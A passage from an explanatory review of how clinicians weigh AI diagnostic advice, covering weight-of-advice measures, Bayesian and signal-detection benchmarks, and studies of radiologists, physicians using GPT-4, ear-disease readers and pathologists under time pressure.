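Here σ_d and σ_t are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the doctor's and the tool's errors. With a typical error of 10 points for the doctor and 5 for the tool, w is 100/125, or 80%, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 4.5 points. A doctor who moved only 37% of the way would have a typical error of 6.6 points, which is better than her own 10 but worse than the 5 she would get by copying the tool.

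Much of this gain disappears if the doctor and the tool tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging two independent estimates that are each typically off by 10 points reduces the typical error to 7.1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 9.5, and any bias they share remains.

For a diagnosis, the doctor can multiply the odds by the tool's likelihood ratio instead of averaging. Like averaging, this helps only if the tool's evidence adds to the doctor's own.

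### Why advice gets too little weight

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Moving a third of the way toward a poor adviser may be reasonable. But *Context of advice* explains that an adviser at least as good as oneself deserves at least half the weight, and people gave slightly less than that even to advisers who seemed good. These experiments concern advice in general, so the percentages may not apply to clinicians.

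People may discount advice because they anchor on their own first estimate, or because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives both explanations. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, traced the discount to confidence in one's first answer and low trust in the advice. Ignorance of the adviser's quality can't fully explain it. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers told them how they compared with the adviser. They still missed an average of 13% of the available gain in accuracy. But people combine estimates well when their own is not among them, according to *Context of advice*.

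So anchoring can support either side of the dispute. Critics of tools worry that a doctor will stay too close to the tool's diagnosis, while these researchers find that people stay too close to their own. Which error is more likely probably depends on whether the doctor commits to a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

*Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. That can be sensible, because an expert has less to gain than a novice from the same adviser, and a doctor who has examined the patient may have information the tool lacks.

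In at least one clinical study, though, resisting a tool's advice left errors uncorrected. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI system that identifies a dangerously narrowed heart valve from ultrasound measurements. The system identified every severe case that independent reviewers had confirmed. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases, mostly in patients whose pressure difference across the valve was deceptively low. Their reports changed little when they had the AI's help, and the most experienced cardiologists changed theirs least. Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that expertise can protect doctors from a tool's mistakes, but here it also seems to have kept them from correcting their own. The researchers had selected the patients, so the misdiagnosis rate may not apply to an ordinary clinic.

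### Radiologists who count the same image twice

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians combine a tool's probability with their own comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. In different rounds, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. Five specialists in chest radiology supplied the reference diagnoses, so accuracy here means agreement with their pooled opinion.

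The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, it scored 0.85, and the best statistical combination of AI and radiologist scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's advice brought the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's on average, but their average accuracy did not improve, whereas the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The advice helped when the AI gave a very low probability of disease and did harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range.

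To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log(reported odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who updates correctly has b = d = 1 and uses the advice's likelihood ratio given what she has already seen. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. With these weights, advice with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move the doctor in the invented embolism case from 10% to about 17%, instead of to 31%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares its own experiment on AI recommendations with these data and finds that participants in both underweighted the AI.

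But underweighting cannot explain why advice sometimes made radiologists perform worse. Agarwal and colleagues show that a person whose only error is underweighting never does worse with advice, because they still move in the right direction, just not far enough. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image.

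Treating an AI's estimate as independent evidence can move a clinician in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who has noticed a shadow on an X-ray puts the probability of disease at 60%. The AI's estimate is 30%. If she treats that estimate as independent, it looks like further evidence of disease because it is well above 10%, and with the weights above she would move up to about 67%. But the AI's estimate already reflects the shadow, and it is half of hers, which is normally a reason to move down.

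In the model, the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction like this in 22.5% of readings, and the AI's advice increased their error by about 4 percentage points. In another 25.1%, they moved the right way but not too far, and the advice reduced their error by 9.5 points. In the remaining readings, where they could overshoot, the advice increased their error by about 3 points, so the effects almost cancel out overall.

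Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not necessarily help. If the radiologist with the 60% estimate gave the AI's output full weight and still ignored the overlap, she would move to 85%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's advice. Even when they assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, they assigned radiologists to only about half the cases, and in most of those the radiologists did better without the advice. This result supports the claim that the AI's output is valuable evidence, but undermines the assumption that a clinician will gain from seeing it.

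### Physicians advised by GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found an even larger gap between a tool's score alone and physicians' scores when using it. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult vignettes based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the reasoning with a method similar to the one used in the trial in Pakistan. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it after adjustment (interval 2 to 30).

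The trial doesn't establish that physicians failed to take good advice, though defenders of tools can read it that way. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote theirs with no special training, so some physicians may never have received the answers that scored 92%. Sánchez points out that poor prompting, anchoring on a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions are all untested explanations. The 92% also comes from only three runs on six cases, which clinicians had already summarized for the model.

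A second trial, reported in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), came closer to testing whether physicians would take advice they were given. Fifty physicians saw an electrocardiogram and a video of an actor describing tiredness and breathlessness after a walk. The case was designed to test chest-pain decisions, and the patient was a white man for half the physicians and a Black woman for the rest. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. For two questions everyone saw the same prepared response, and for the other two they questioned the model themselves.

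Average scores rose from 47% to 65% with the male patient and from 63% to 80% with the female patient. Much of the improvement came on the question of where to send the patient. At first, only 12% of the physicians chose the emergency department, the correct answer, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. These physicians were evidently willing to drop a first decision when GPT-4 advised against it.

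It is harder to say how far the physicians' revisions were warranted, because the study used only one clinical case and no group reconsidered its answers without advice. GPT-4 could not view the electrocardiogram, so the researchers described it in words, including an abnormality that some physicians had apparently missed in the image. Goh and colleagues doubt that including it mattered, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without that finding. If it did matter, the physicians were right to respond to it, but whoever read the electrocardiogram deserves part of the credit.

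ChatGPT's advice also varied. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the incorrect answer most physicians had started with. Being open to the advice could then have confirmed their mistake.

### Accuracy for this kind of patient

A tool's published accuracy is an average over the patients its developers tested it on, but a doctor needs to know how it performs on patients like hers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites a review in which most radiology algorithms lost some accuracy on data from outside the original setting. It also describes image classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages that failed on children's wrists, where growth plates make normal bone look different. The best weight for such a tool's advice might be 80% for an adult and close to zero for a child.

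Clinicians don't reliably make that adjustment. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians made the right treatment decision in 62% of cases without AI, but only 50% when they saw inaccurate predictions. The 12-point drop matches Goddard's estimate. So the case for moving toward a tool's advice is strongest when a hospital has checked the tool on its own patients, and weak for a patient unlike any in the developers' data.

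### Corrections and losses in the ear-disease study

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, recorded both the errors that clinicians corrected and the correct answers they changed to wrong ones after seeing an AI's classification. Three professors and ten residents at a hospital in Seoul each classified 100 photographs of eardrums as showing a perforation with chronic infection, fluid behind the drum, or neither. Three months later they classified the same photographs again with the AI's classifications in front of them. The AI was correct on 95 of the 100.

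| Readers | Correct at first | Errors corrected | Correct diagnoses lost | Share of correct diagnoses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 236 of 300 | 48 | 15 | 6.4% |
| 5 senior residents | 325 of 500 | 155 | 11 | 3.4% |
| 5 junior residents | 272 of 500 | 181 | 20 | 7.4% |
| All | 833 of 1,300 | 384 | 46 | 5.5% |

The result is a clear success by net accuracy, which rose from 64% to 90%. The readers corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 correct ones to wrong, a net gain of 338. That is more than eight corrections for every loss, about twice the ratio in Westbrook's data. An analysis that counted only losses would have missed the corrections.

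Even the count of 46 losses overstates the harm from following the AI. In 33 of these cases, the AI had agreed with the reader's correct first diagnosis, so its advice could not have pushed the reader away from it. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to readers being inconsistent over three months. In the other 13 cases, the AI disagreed with a reader who had been right.

Thirteen in 1,300 is only 1%, but the published counts imply that there were only 41 to 46 assessments in which the reader was right and the AI wrong. Readers therefore gave up a correct diagnosis about 30% of the time when the AI contradicted it, compared with about 4% when the AI agreed. The 338 is more useful for judging whether the tool improves diagnosis overall, but the 30% matters more for judging whether doctors can catch its mistakes, and it gives the critics considerable support.

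The size of the benefit is less certain than it looks in the table. Everyone read without the AI first, so some of the improvement could reflect learning or memory. The reference diagnoses are a bigger problem, because the same two ear specialists labeled both the photographs used to train the AI and the 100 used to test the readers, without a surgical or other objective check. The researchers discarded any photograph on which the two disagreed. A professor who moved toward the AI was therefore partly moving toward those specialists' opinions, and the researchers counted that as a correction even if the specialists were wrong.

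Whether the tool is beneficial overall also depends on how much harm it does to lose a correct diagnosis. If a loss does as much harm as a correction does good, the tool's benefit easily outweighs its harm. Taking all the losses in the table at face value, a loss would have to be about eight times as bad to cancel the benefit across all readers, but only about three times as bad among the professors. A good argument for equal weights is that a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient when the doctor reached it unaided. The argument weakens when the patients who lose a correct diagnosis could have been identified in advance, because the hospital could then have withheld the tool's advice for them and kept most of the benefit.

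The study shows signs of this pattern. Some of the professors' losses came from ears they had correctly judged free of both diseases, then labeled as diseased after seeing the AI's classification. The professors also wrongly diagnosed fluid behind the eardrum more often than the residents did. Yi and colleagues left completely normal ears out of the test, although these are common in ordinary practice, so the study can't show how many healthy patients would receive a false diagnosis.

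## How to tell a warranted change from a lost standard

In the ear-disease study, readers abandoned a correct diagnosis about 30% of the time when the AI contradicted it. This doesn't show that they were unreasonable, because anyone who sensibly relies on an accurate tool will sometimes accept its errors. To judge whether a change was warranted, an observer can compare it with the change the evidence justified, vary the wording and the patient separately, or measure how far the reader's cut-off moves over many cases.

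### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has a slight fever and a fast pulse two days after a hip operation. Her doctor puts the probability of sepsis at 15%. The benefit of antibiotics to a patient with sepsis would be four times the harm to a patient without it, so the treatment threshold is 20% and the doctor waits. Then a tool in the hospital's record system flags the patient for sepsis.

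The tool flags 64% of patients with sepsis and 8% of patients without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If the same ratio holds among patients who look like this one to the doctor, her new odds are:

15/85 × 8 = 1.41, a probability of 58.5%

That is well above 20%, so starting antibiotics is a warranted change of plan.

Now suppose the tool raised the flag mostly because of the fever and the fast pulse, which the doctor has already counted. Among patients with both signs after an operation, it might flag 90% of those with sepsis and 75% of those without. The flag then adds a ratio of only 1.2:

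15/85 × 1.2 = 0.21, a probability of 17.5%

A doctor who starts antibiotics because of this flag has changed her plan without enough reason, although the tool's message and its published accuracy are the same as before.

To decide, she only needs to know whether the flag's ratio is at least about 1.4, which is enough to raise her odds from 0.176 (a probability of 15%) to 0.25 (20%). A hospital could check this by recording doctors' estimates before the flag appears and finding out later which patients had sepsis. If doctors' estimates of 15% are accurate on average, and 58% of the flagged patients in that group turn out to have sepsis, the flag's ratio for these doctors is about 8.

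The absence of a flag is also evidence, and it can be informative even when a flag from the same tool adds almost nothing. In the second version, the tool fails to flag 10% of patients with sepsis and 25% of those without, a ratio of 0.4, so when such a patient isn't flagged, the doctor should lower her estimate from 15% to about 6.6%.

The benchmark applies only to the change in the doctor's estimate. If she reached her initial 15% because a colleague had dismissed the fever as normal after surgery, she may have anchored before using the tool, and even a perfectly calculated update would carry that error forward.

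### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition confuses a person's beliefs about the tool's accuracy with how well she uses the information she has. The definition also relies on hindsight. When the doctor rightly treats patients with a 58.5% chance of sepsis, about four in ten won't have it, and the definition would count each of those treatments as over-reliance.

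Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own judgement and the tool's recommendation, and picks the judgement or the recommendation, whichever has the better expected result. They define reliance as the share of disagreements with the tool in which a person follows it. They separate the accuracy a person loses by following the tool too often or too rarely (reliance loss) from the accuracy lost by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

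Doctors can lose accuracy by following a tool in the wrong cases or by following it too rarely. In an invented example, three doctors each disagree with a tool about the same 100 scans, and either the doctor or the tool is right each time. The tool is right about 80% of the 50 clear scans and 30% of the 50 blurred ones. The first doctor follows it on all the clear scans and none of the blurred ones, and would get 75 right. The second also follows it 50 times, but without regard to image quality, and would get 50 right. This doctor needs help recognizing when the tool is reliable. The third follows it on just 30 of the clear scans and would get 63 right, so this doctor needs to trust it more.

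The two ways of scoring can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites its sources. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, physicians kept a correct answer when CORA's was wrong only 64.6% of the time, and they took CORA's advice 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong.

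Judged by expected accuracy, the physicians relied on CORA too little, even though they gave up a third of their correct answers when its advice was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by copying it. In the 219 decisions where only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 171 (78%), but physicians switched to its correct answer or abandoned their own correct one in only 127 (58%). The questions came from public examination sets that may have been in the model's training data, so its 87.5% accuracy might not hold for real patients.

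### The crossed test

The Bayesian benchmark needs a likelihood ratio, which is often unknown. A crossed test doesn't need one. The researcher first varies the wording of the advice or the anchor for the same patient, then keeps these fixed and varies the patient. The judgement shouldn't change with the wording, but it should change when the patients differ enough.

The invented probabilities below come from four doctors. Each judges a low-risk and a high-risk patient, with the tool's message worded neutrally or alarmingly.

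| Pattern | Low risk, neutral | Low risk, alarming | High risk, neutral | High risk, alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Responsive but biased | 10% | 25% | 60% | 82% |
| Standard lost | 15% | 70% | 15% | 70% |
| Rigid | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The responsive doctor follows the patient's condition and ignores the message's tone. The biased doctor also distinguishes between the patients, but triples her estimate of the odds whenever the message is alarming. With a treatment threshold of 20%, her bias leads her to treat the low-risk patient unnecessarily but doesn't change how she treats the high-risk one, so an experiment with only high-risk patients would miss the harm. The doctor in the third row bases the estimate entirely on the message, so two very different patients get the same treatment.

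The rigid doctor never reacts to the wording, so she would look as sound as the responsive doctor in an experiment that varies only the wording. But failing to revise a judgment when the patient's condition changes is also anchoring, as with the man who lost his leg. The experiments by Brewer and by Popovich changed the anchor or slant while keeping the case fixed, so they could detect an irrelevant influence but couldn't show how well the same doctors would have responded to a sicker patient.

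The biased doctor and the rigid doctor each meet half of the definition of a lost standard, but the table uses the term only for a doctor who meets both halves. The distinction matters because rewording the message might correct a constant bias, whereas a doctor who isn't responding to the patient has to look at the case again.

Researchers who show one doctor both versions of a case have to stop her from remembering the first. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* reports a design that partly addresses this problem. Colposcopists, who examine the cervix through a magnifying instrument, judged cases with and without the result of the patient's cell test, in two rounds six weeks apart. Thirty-eight colposcopists completed both rounds. One group began without the result and the other with it, so practice could not favour the same condition in everyone.

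A cell test is real evidence about the cervix, so doctors should react to it. A fully crossed test would also vary something irrelevant, such as the colour in which the result appears. Randomly assigning each doctor one version avoids the problem of doctors remembering an earlier version. This method measures the average effect of the wording but doesn't show which doctors are prone to it.

### Legitimate reasons for different advice on the same findings

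Two patients with identical findings can properly receive different advice, and so can one patient on two occasions. An observer who ignores these reasons will find lost standards everywhere:

- Patients differ in what they want to avoid. If the woman with the fever has had a severe bowel infection after antibiotics and dreads another, she may count the harm of needless treatment as twice as large. Her threshold then rises from 20% to 33%.
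- Prevalence differs between places and seasons. Findings with a combined likelihood ratio of 3 give a probability of about 14% where 5% of such patients have the disease, and 43% where 20% do.
- Capacity can alter the risks of a plan. When the only scanner is out of order, a scan may require an ambulance journey that is dangerous for a very sick patient.
- A new guideline can change the weight of a finding or the threshold for treatment, because trials have shown more benefit or harm than doctors had assumed.

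A hospital that is short of beds may admit only the sickest patients, even though nothing has changed for the patients it sends home. This decision about how to share care among patients can be defensible, but it does not fit this reference's definition of a warranted change. The hospital should openly say that it is responding to a bed shortage instead of letting people mistake the decision for a diagnosis.

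A new guideline replaces the standard, so doctors who follow it should apply it to every patient it covers, however the tool presents its message. Random assignment balances all four reasons between the groups in an experiment, but they may not be balanced in hospital records. If doctors order fewer scans in the month after an alert is reworded, the cause may be a broken scanner rather than the new wording.

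### Signal detection over many cases

With enough patients whose diagnoses are known, an observer can estimate the reader's cut-off directly. The calculation starts from the hit rate, which is the share of diseased patients whom the reader calls diseased, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy patients whom she calls diseased:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

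The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the reader a weaker or stronger impression of disease. The strength of these impressions follows one normal curve for healthy patients and another of equal width for diseased patients, with their centres d′ apart. The reader says "diseased" when the impression is stronger than her cut-off c, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means she leans towards saying "diseased".

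Suppose a reader working alone has 80% hits and 20% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. In cases that a tool has flagged, she has 90% hits and 34% false alarms, so d′ is 1.69 and c is −0.43. Her own reading separates sick patients from healthy ones no better than before, but she calls flagged patients sick more readily. Someone who saw only the extra false alarms might conclude that the tool had biased her.

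Yet she should lower her cut-off when a useful tool raises a flag. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the reasoning. Let β be the likelihood ratio of an impression that lies exactly at the cut-off. For the two normal curves, ln β = c × d′. An independent flag with likelihood ratio L multiplies the odds of disease by L, so the reader can act on an impression whose own ratio is L times smaller. That lowers ln β by ln L, and the warranted shift in the cut-off is:

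change in c = −ln(L)/d′

For the reader with a d′ of 1.68, a flag with a ratio of 8 warrants a shift of −1.24, and one with a ratio of 1.2 warrants −0.11. Her actual shift of −0.43 is about a third of what the strong flag warrants and about four times what the weak one does. It would be right for a flag with a ratio of about 2. An observer therefore has to judge a shift in the cut-off by its size, since a shift is not a fault in itself.

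A clinician who uses an alert well has two cut-offs, one for patients it flags and one for the rest. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) traces this idea to Robinson and Sorkin in 1985. In an example by Meyer and Kuchar, the clinician and the alert each have a d′ of 1, and a missed case counts as twice as bad as a false alarm. The best cut-off is −0.69 without the alert, −1.32 when it goes off and 0.31 when it does not. Pooling flagged and unflagged cases partly cancels these opposite shifts, so an analyst needs to calculate the two cut-offs separately.

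Meyer and Kuchar divide the observed gap between the two cut-offs by the best possible gap, both expressed as ln β. A ratio below 1 indicates too little trust in the alert, and a ratio above 1 indicates too much. In the experiments they review, people usually shifted their cut-offs less than they should have for informative alerts but still responded to worthless ones. Most of those experiments used sounds, line patterns or simulated factory work, so the finding may not apply to clinicians. If it did, clinicians would be adjusting too little for a tool's accuracy, and the same doctor could rely too little on a good tool and too much on a bad one.

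The signal-detection test also indicates how much improvement to expect. When the reader and the alert each have a d′ of 1, Meyer and Kuchar calculate that the best combination of the two reaches only about 1.3. If the alert's d′ is 0.5, the best combination reaches 1.08, and a reader who trusts that alert too much can do worse than she would alone.

These results assume that, given the patient's true condition, the alert's information is independent of the reader's. When both judge the same scan, L has to be the ratio that the alert adds to the reader's own judgment, like the 1.2 in the sepsis example. An analyst who uses the published ratio of 8 instead would set the warranted shift far too high and could mistake an over-reliant reader for a cautious one.

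### Weight of advice and its limits

For numerical estimates, researchers usually measure how far someone moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

A doctor who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator, the difference between the two, is zero. It is erratic when they are close. A doctor who starts at 58%, sees 60% and finishes at 54% has a weight of −2, though she moved only four points. Many researchers replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides movement away from the advice or beyond it.

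Some studies avoid such values with a normalized version, which divides the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the doctor moved toward the advice or away from it. If a doctor starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and drops to 30%, the ordinary weight is −0.5. The normalized weight is 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way toward the advice.

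Neither version has a single correct value. The averaging rule implies that a weight of 0.9 may be sensible for one tool and reckless for another.

### Estimating tumour cells with an AI

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment to which all these questions apply. Twenty-eight pathology staff (25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician) each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast or bowel tissue. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation when the sample contains too few tumour cells. The minimum for direct DNA sequencing is 25%.

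All participants first judged the images alone. Two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI's estimate, markings of the cells it had detected, and example images to explain its reasoning. In each round, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and often far from correct on the others.

Rosbach and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted each participant's second estimate from their first estimate and the AI's estimate. The coefficient was 0.55 for the participant's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's coefficient was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. They interpret the AI's positive coefficient as anchoring on the AI, and the increase as stronger anchoring under time pressure.

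A positive coefficient does not establish anchoring, because anyone who makes sensible use of an informative tool will have one. The AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 comparisons and further away in 234, so a weight near 0.5 is plausible. Rosbach and colleagues point out that 0.44 exceeds the roughly 30% weight that people typically give to advice. But the 30% figure describes what people do, and they cite a weight of 50% as rational when the advice is independent and well meant.

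The greater weight participants gave the AI under time pressure may be sensible too. Their unaided estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the AI's typical error were also 13.6 points, and independent of the participants' errors, the best weight to give it under the averaging rule would rise from 50% to 56% with the countdown. The observed rise was similar, at seven points. This doesn't prove that participants adjusted for their own haste, because leaning on the AI to save effort would produce the same result.

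Average error also fell with the AI, to 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but some of it may come from seeing the images a second time, because everyone used the AI in the second round.

### What an unaided second reading would have looked like

The experiment had no group that estimated the images twice without the AI. This matters because the regression would have given the AI's estimate a positive coefficient even if no participant had looked at it. Each first estimate would still contain some random error, and the AI's estimate would still carry information about the true percentage, so the two together would predict the second estimate better than the first estimate alone. If the AI were as accurate as the participants and every estimate had its own independent error, the AI's estimate and the first estimate would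 have equal coefficients.

Real readers repeat some of their mistakes on the same image, which would make their own first estimate a better predictor and the AI's a worse one. These data cannot show how much of the 0.44 is due to the AI's influence. Hurried first estimates are less accurate, so some of the rise from 0.41 to 0.48 could have the same innocent explanation.

In a further analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its advice was better than the participant's first estimate and 0.30 when it was worse. This difference is doubtful evidence that participants could partly tell good advice from bad or, as the researchers stress, that they could not fully disregard poor advice. The reason is that the researchers sorted the cases by a truth that participants didn't know. When the AI was closer to the truth, the first estimate was often unusually bad,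 so even an unaided second look would probably have landed nearer to the truth, and therefore to the AI.

The percentage of tumour cells in a sample is hard to estimate consistently. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists differed by more than 20 points on 51 of 136 slides. *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* found an agreement of only 0.59 between local pathologists and an expert committee, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both figures compare different people, but a comparison of two readings by the same person is still missing.

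The closest available figure comes from *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026), a study that trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of lung-tumour cells that stain for the protein PD-L1. On the second day, participants judged 15 of the first day's cases again, under new labels and without an AI. Their second estimate fell on the other side of a 50% cut-off from their first in 380 of 4,441 repeat readings (8.6%), and on the other side of a 1% cut-off in 4.1%.

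These rates matter because Rosbach and colleagues also measured automation bias by changes of side. They counted cases in which the first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, but the AI's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. There were 38 of these harmful reversals among 560 assessments with the AI, and 29 helpful ones in the opposite direction. Because there are only two sides, a participant who changes sides at random in such a case always ends up on the AI's side, so the count of automation bias includes random changes.

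At a rate of 8.6%, random variation would make about 48 of 560 readings change sides. The 67 reversals include only changes made when the AI contradicted the first estimate, so chance would explain at most about 48 of them, and the AI probably caused some of the others if that rate applies here. But the rate comes from a different task, in which the readings were one day apart instead of two weeks, took place right after training, and included many cases near the cut-off. We therefore can't use it to tell how many of the 38 harmful changes would have happened without the AI.

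### What 38 harmful reversals show

Harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones even though average error fell. An estimate can become much more accurate without crossing the 25% line, as when a participant moves from 70% to 45% and the truth is 35%. It can also cross the line with a small change, as when a participant moves from 27% to 23% and the truth is 28%. Most of the harmful reversals were not near misses like this, however, since their average error was 23.6 points. The lower average error is of little use to a laboratory that uses the 25% rule if more samples end up on the wrong side.

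The split of 38 harmful to 29 helpful reversals is also well within what chance would produce if the two were equally likely, so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI made these decisions worse overall. Nor does it show that time pressure made harmful reversals more frequent, because there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. Their average error was larger with the countdown, 27.8 points against 19.4, but the errors varied too much for 19 cases in each group to support a firm conclusion. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the experiment, gives a mean normalized weight of 0.62 for the harmful reversals. This is expected to be higher than the overall 0.51, because crossing the line generally takes a larger move.

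The 38 reversals are 7% of all 560 assessments. Rosbach and colleagues see the match with the 6% to 11% found in other specialties as a sign that automation bias is robust. But the rate is the product of how often the clinician is right while the tool is wrong and how often she then gives way. A rate of 7% could mean that clinicians gave way in 70% of a small group of cases, which would be alarming, or in 10% of a large group, which might be no more than ordinary inconsistency.

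In the data from Chanda and colleagues, the rate at which physicians gave up correct answers after wrong advice from CORA depends heavily on the denominator. They did so 17 times, which is 2.3% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong.

For the pathologists, the corresponding figure would be 38 divided by the number of cases in which the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% and the AI's was on the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues note that participants were mostly reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether it was correct or not. If so, the 67 reversals came from a much larger number of disagreements, and participants' reluctance to change their estimates may also have reduced accuracy. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which is a strength only if they were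 more accurate than the AI.

Two changes to the design would separate the explanations. Some participants could estimate the images twice without the AI, which would measure how much their estimates change on their own. For the others, the researchers could randomly vary the AI's number for the same image, showing 15% to some and 35% to others. Each participant would also judge images with different true percentages. The researchers could then no longer mistake the effect of the AI's number for a return toward the truth, and comparing it with the effect of the true percentage would show which of the four patterns the participants followed.

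## Whether wording and format change decisions when the advice is the same

Suppose a tool calculates that a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis. The hospital could have the doctor's screen show an order to start antibiotics, a red flag or the percentage alone, and she may react differently to each although the calculation is the same. If so, an irrelevant feature may have changed her decision, which meets half the definition of a lost standard. But changing the wording often changes the information too, and most experiments on format have changed both the format and the information.

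| What varies | Example | What may change besides the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Order or flag | "Start antibiotics" or "risk of sepsis" | An order implies that the risk is high enough to treat |
| Number of options | The best treatment alone, or the best three | A longer list covers more treatments but may not single out the best |
| Benefits or costs | "Helps readers find cancers" or "can make readers miss cancers" | Both can be true, and neither follows from the other |
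| Stated error rate | With or without "wrong in one case in ten" | The doctor learns how much weight the advice deserves |
| Record | The hospital saves the tool's result or deletes it | Nothing about the patient, but the doctor may fear blame for disagreeing |

Few pairs of messages are strictly equivalent. "Right in nine cases out of ten" and "wrong in one case out of ten" are equivalent because each follows from the other. A sepsis flag is not equivalent to an order to start antibiotics, because a doctor whose treatment threshold is 40% can take the flag's 30% risk seriously and still wait. The order conflicts with her threshold as well as her estimate.

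### Orders and flags on a crisis line

The best-known evidence that a softer format protects clinicians comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training to handle eight calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants could send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if he might turn violent. They randomly varied whether each call summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was a Muslim.

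One group decided without advice. The other four saw suggestions from GPT-2, a language model further trained for the experiment. For two of these groups, the model suggested calling the police equally often whatever the man's race or religion. For the other two, it suggested this much more often for African-American or Muslim men. Participants did not know that the model could be biased (Nadis, 2022, *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*).

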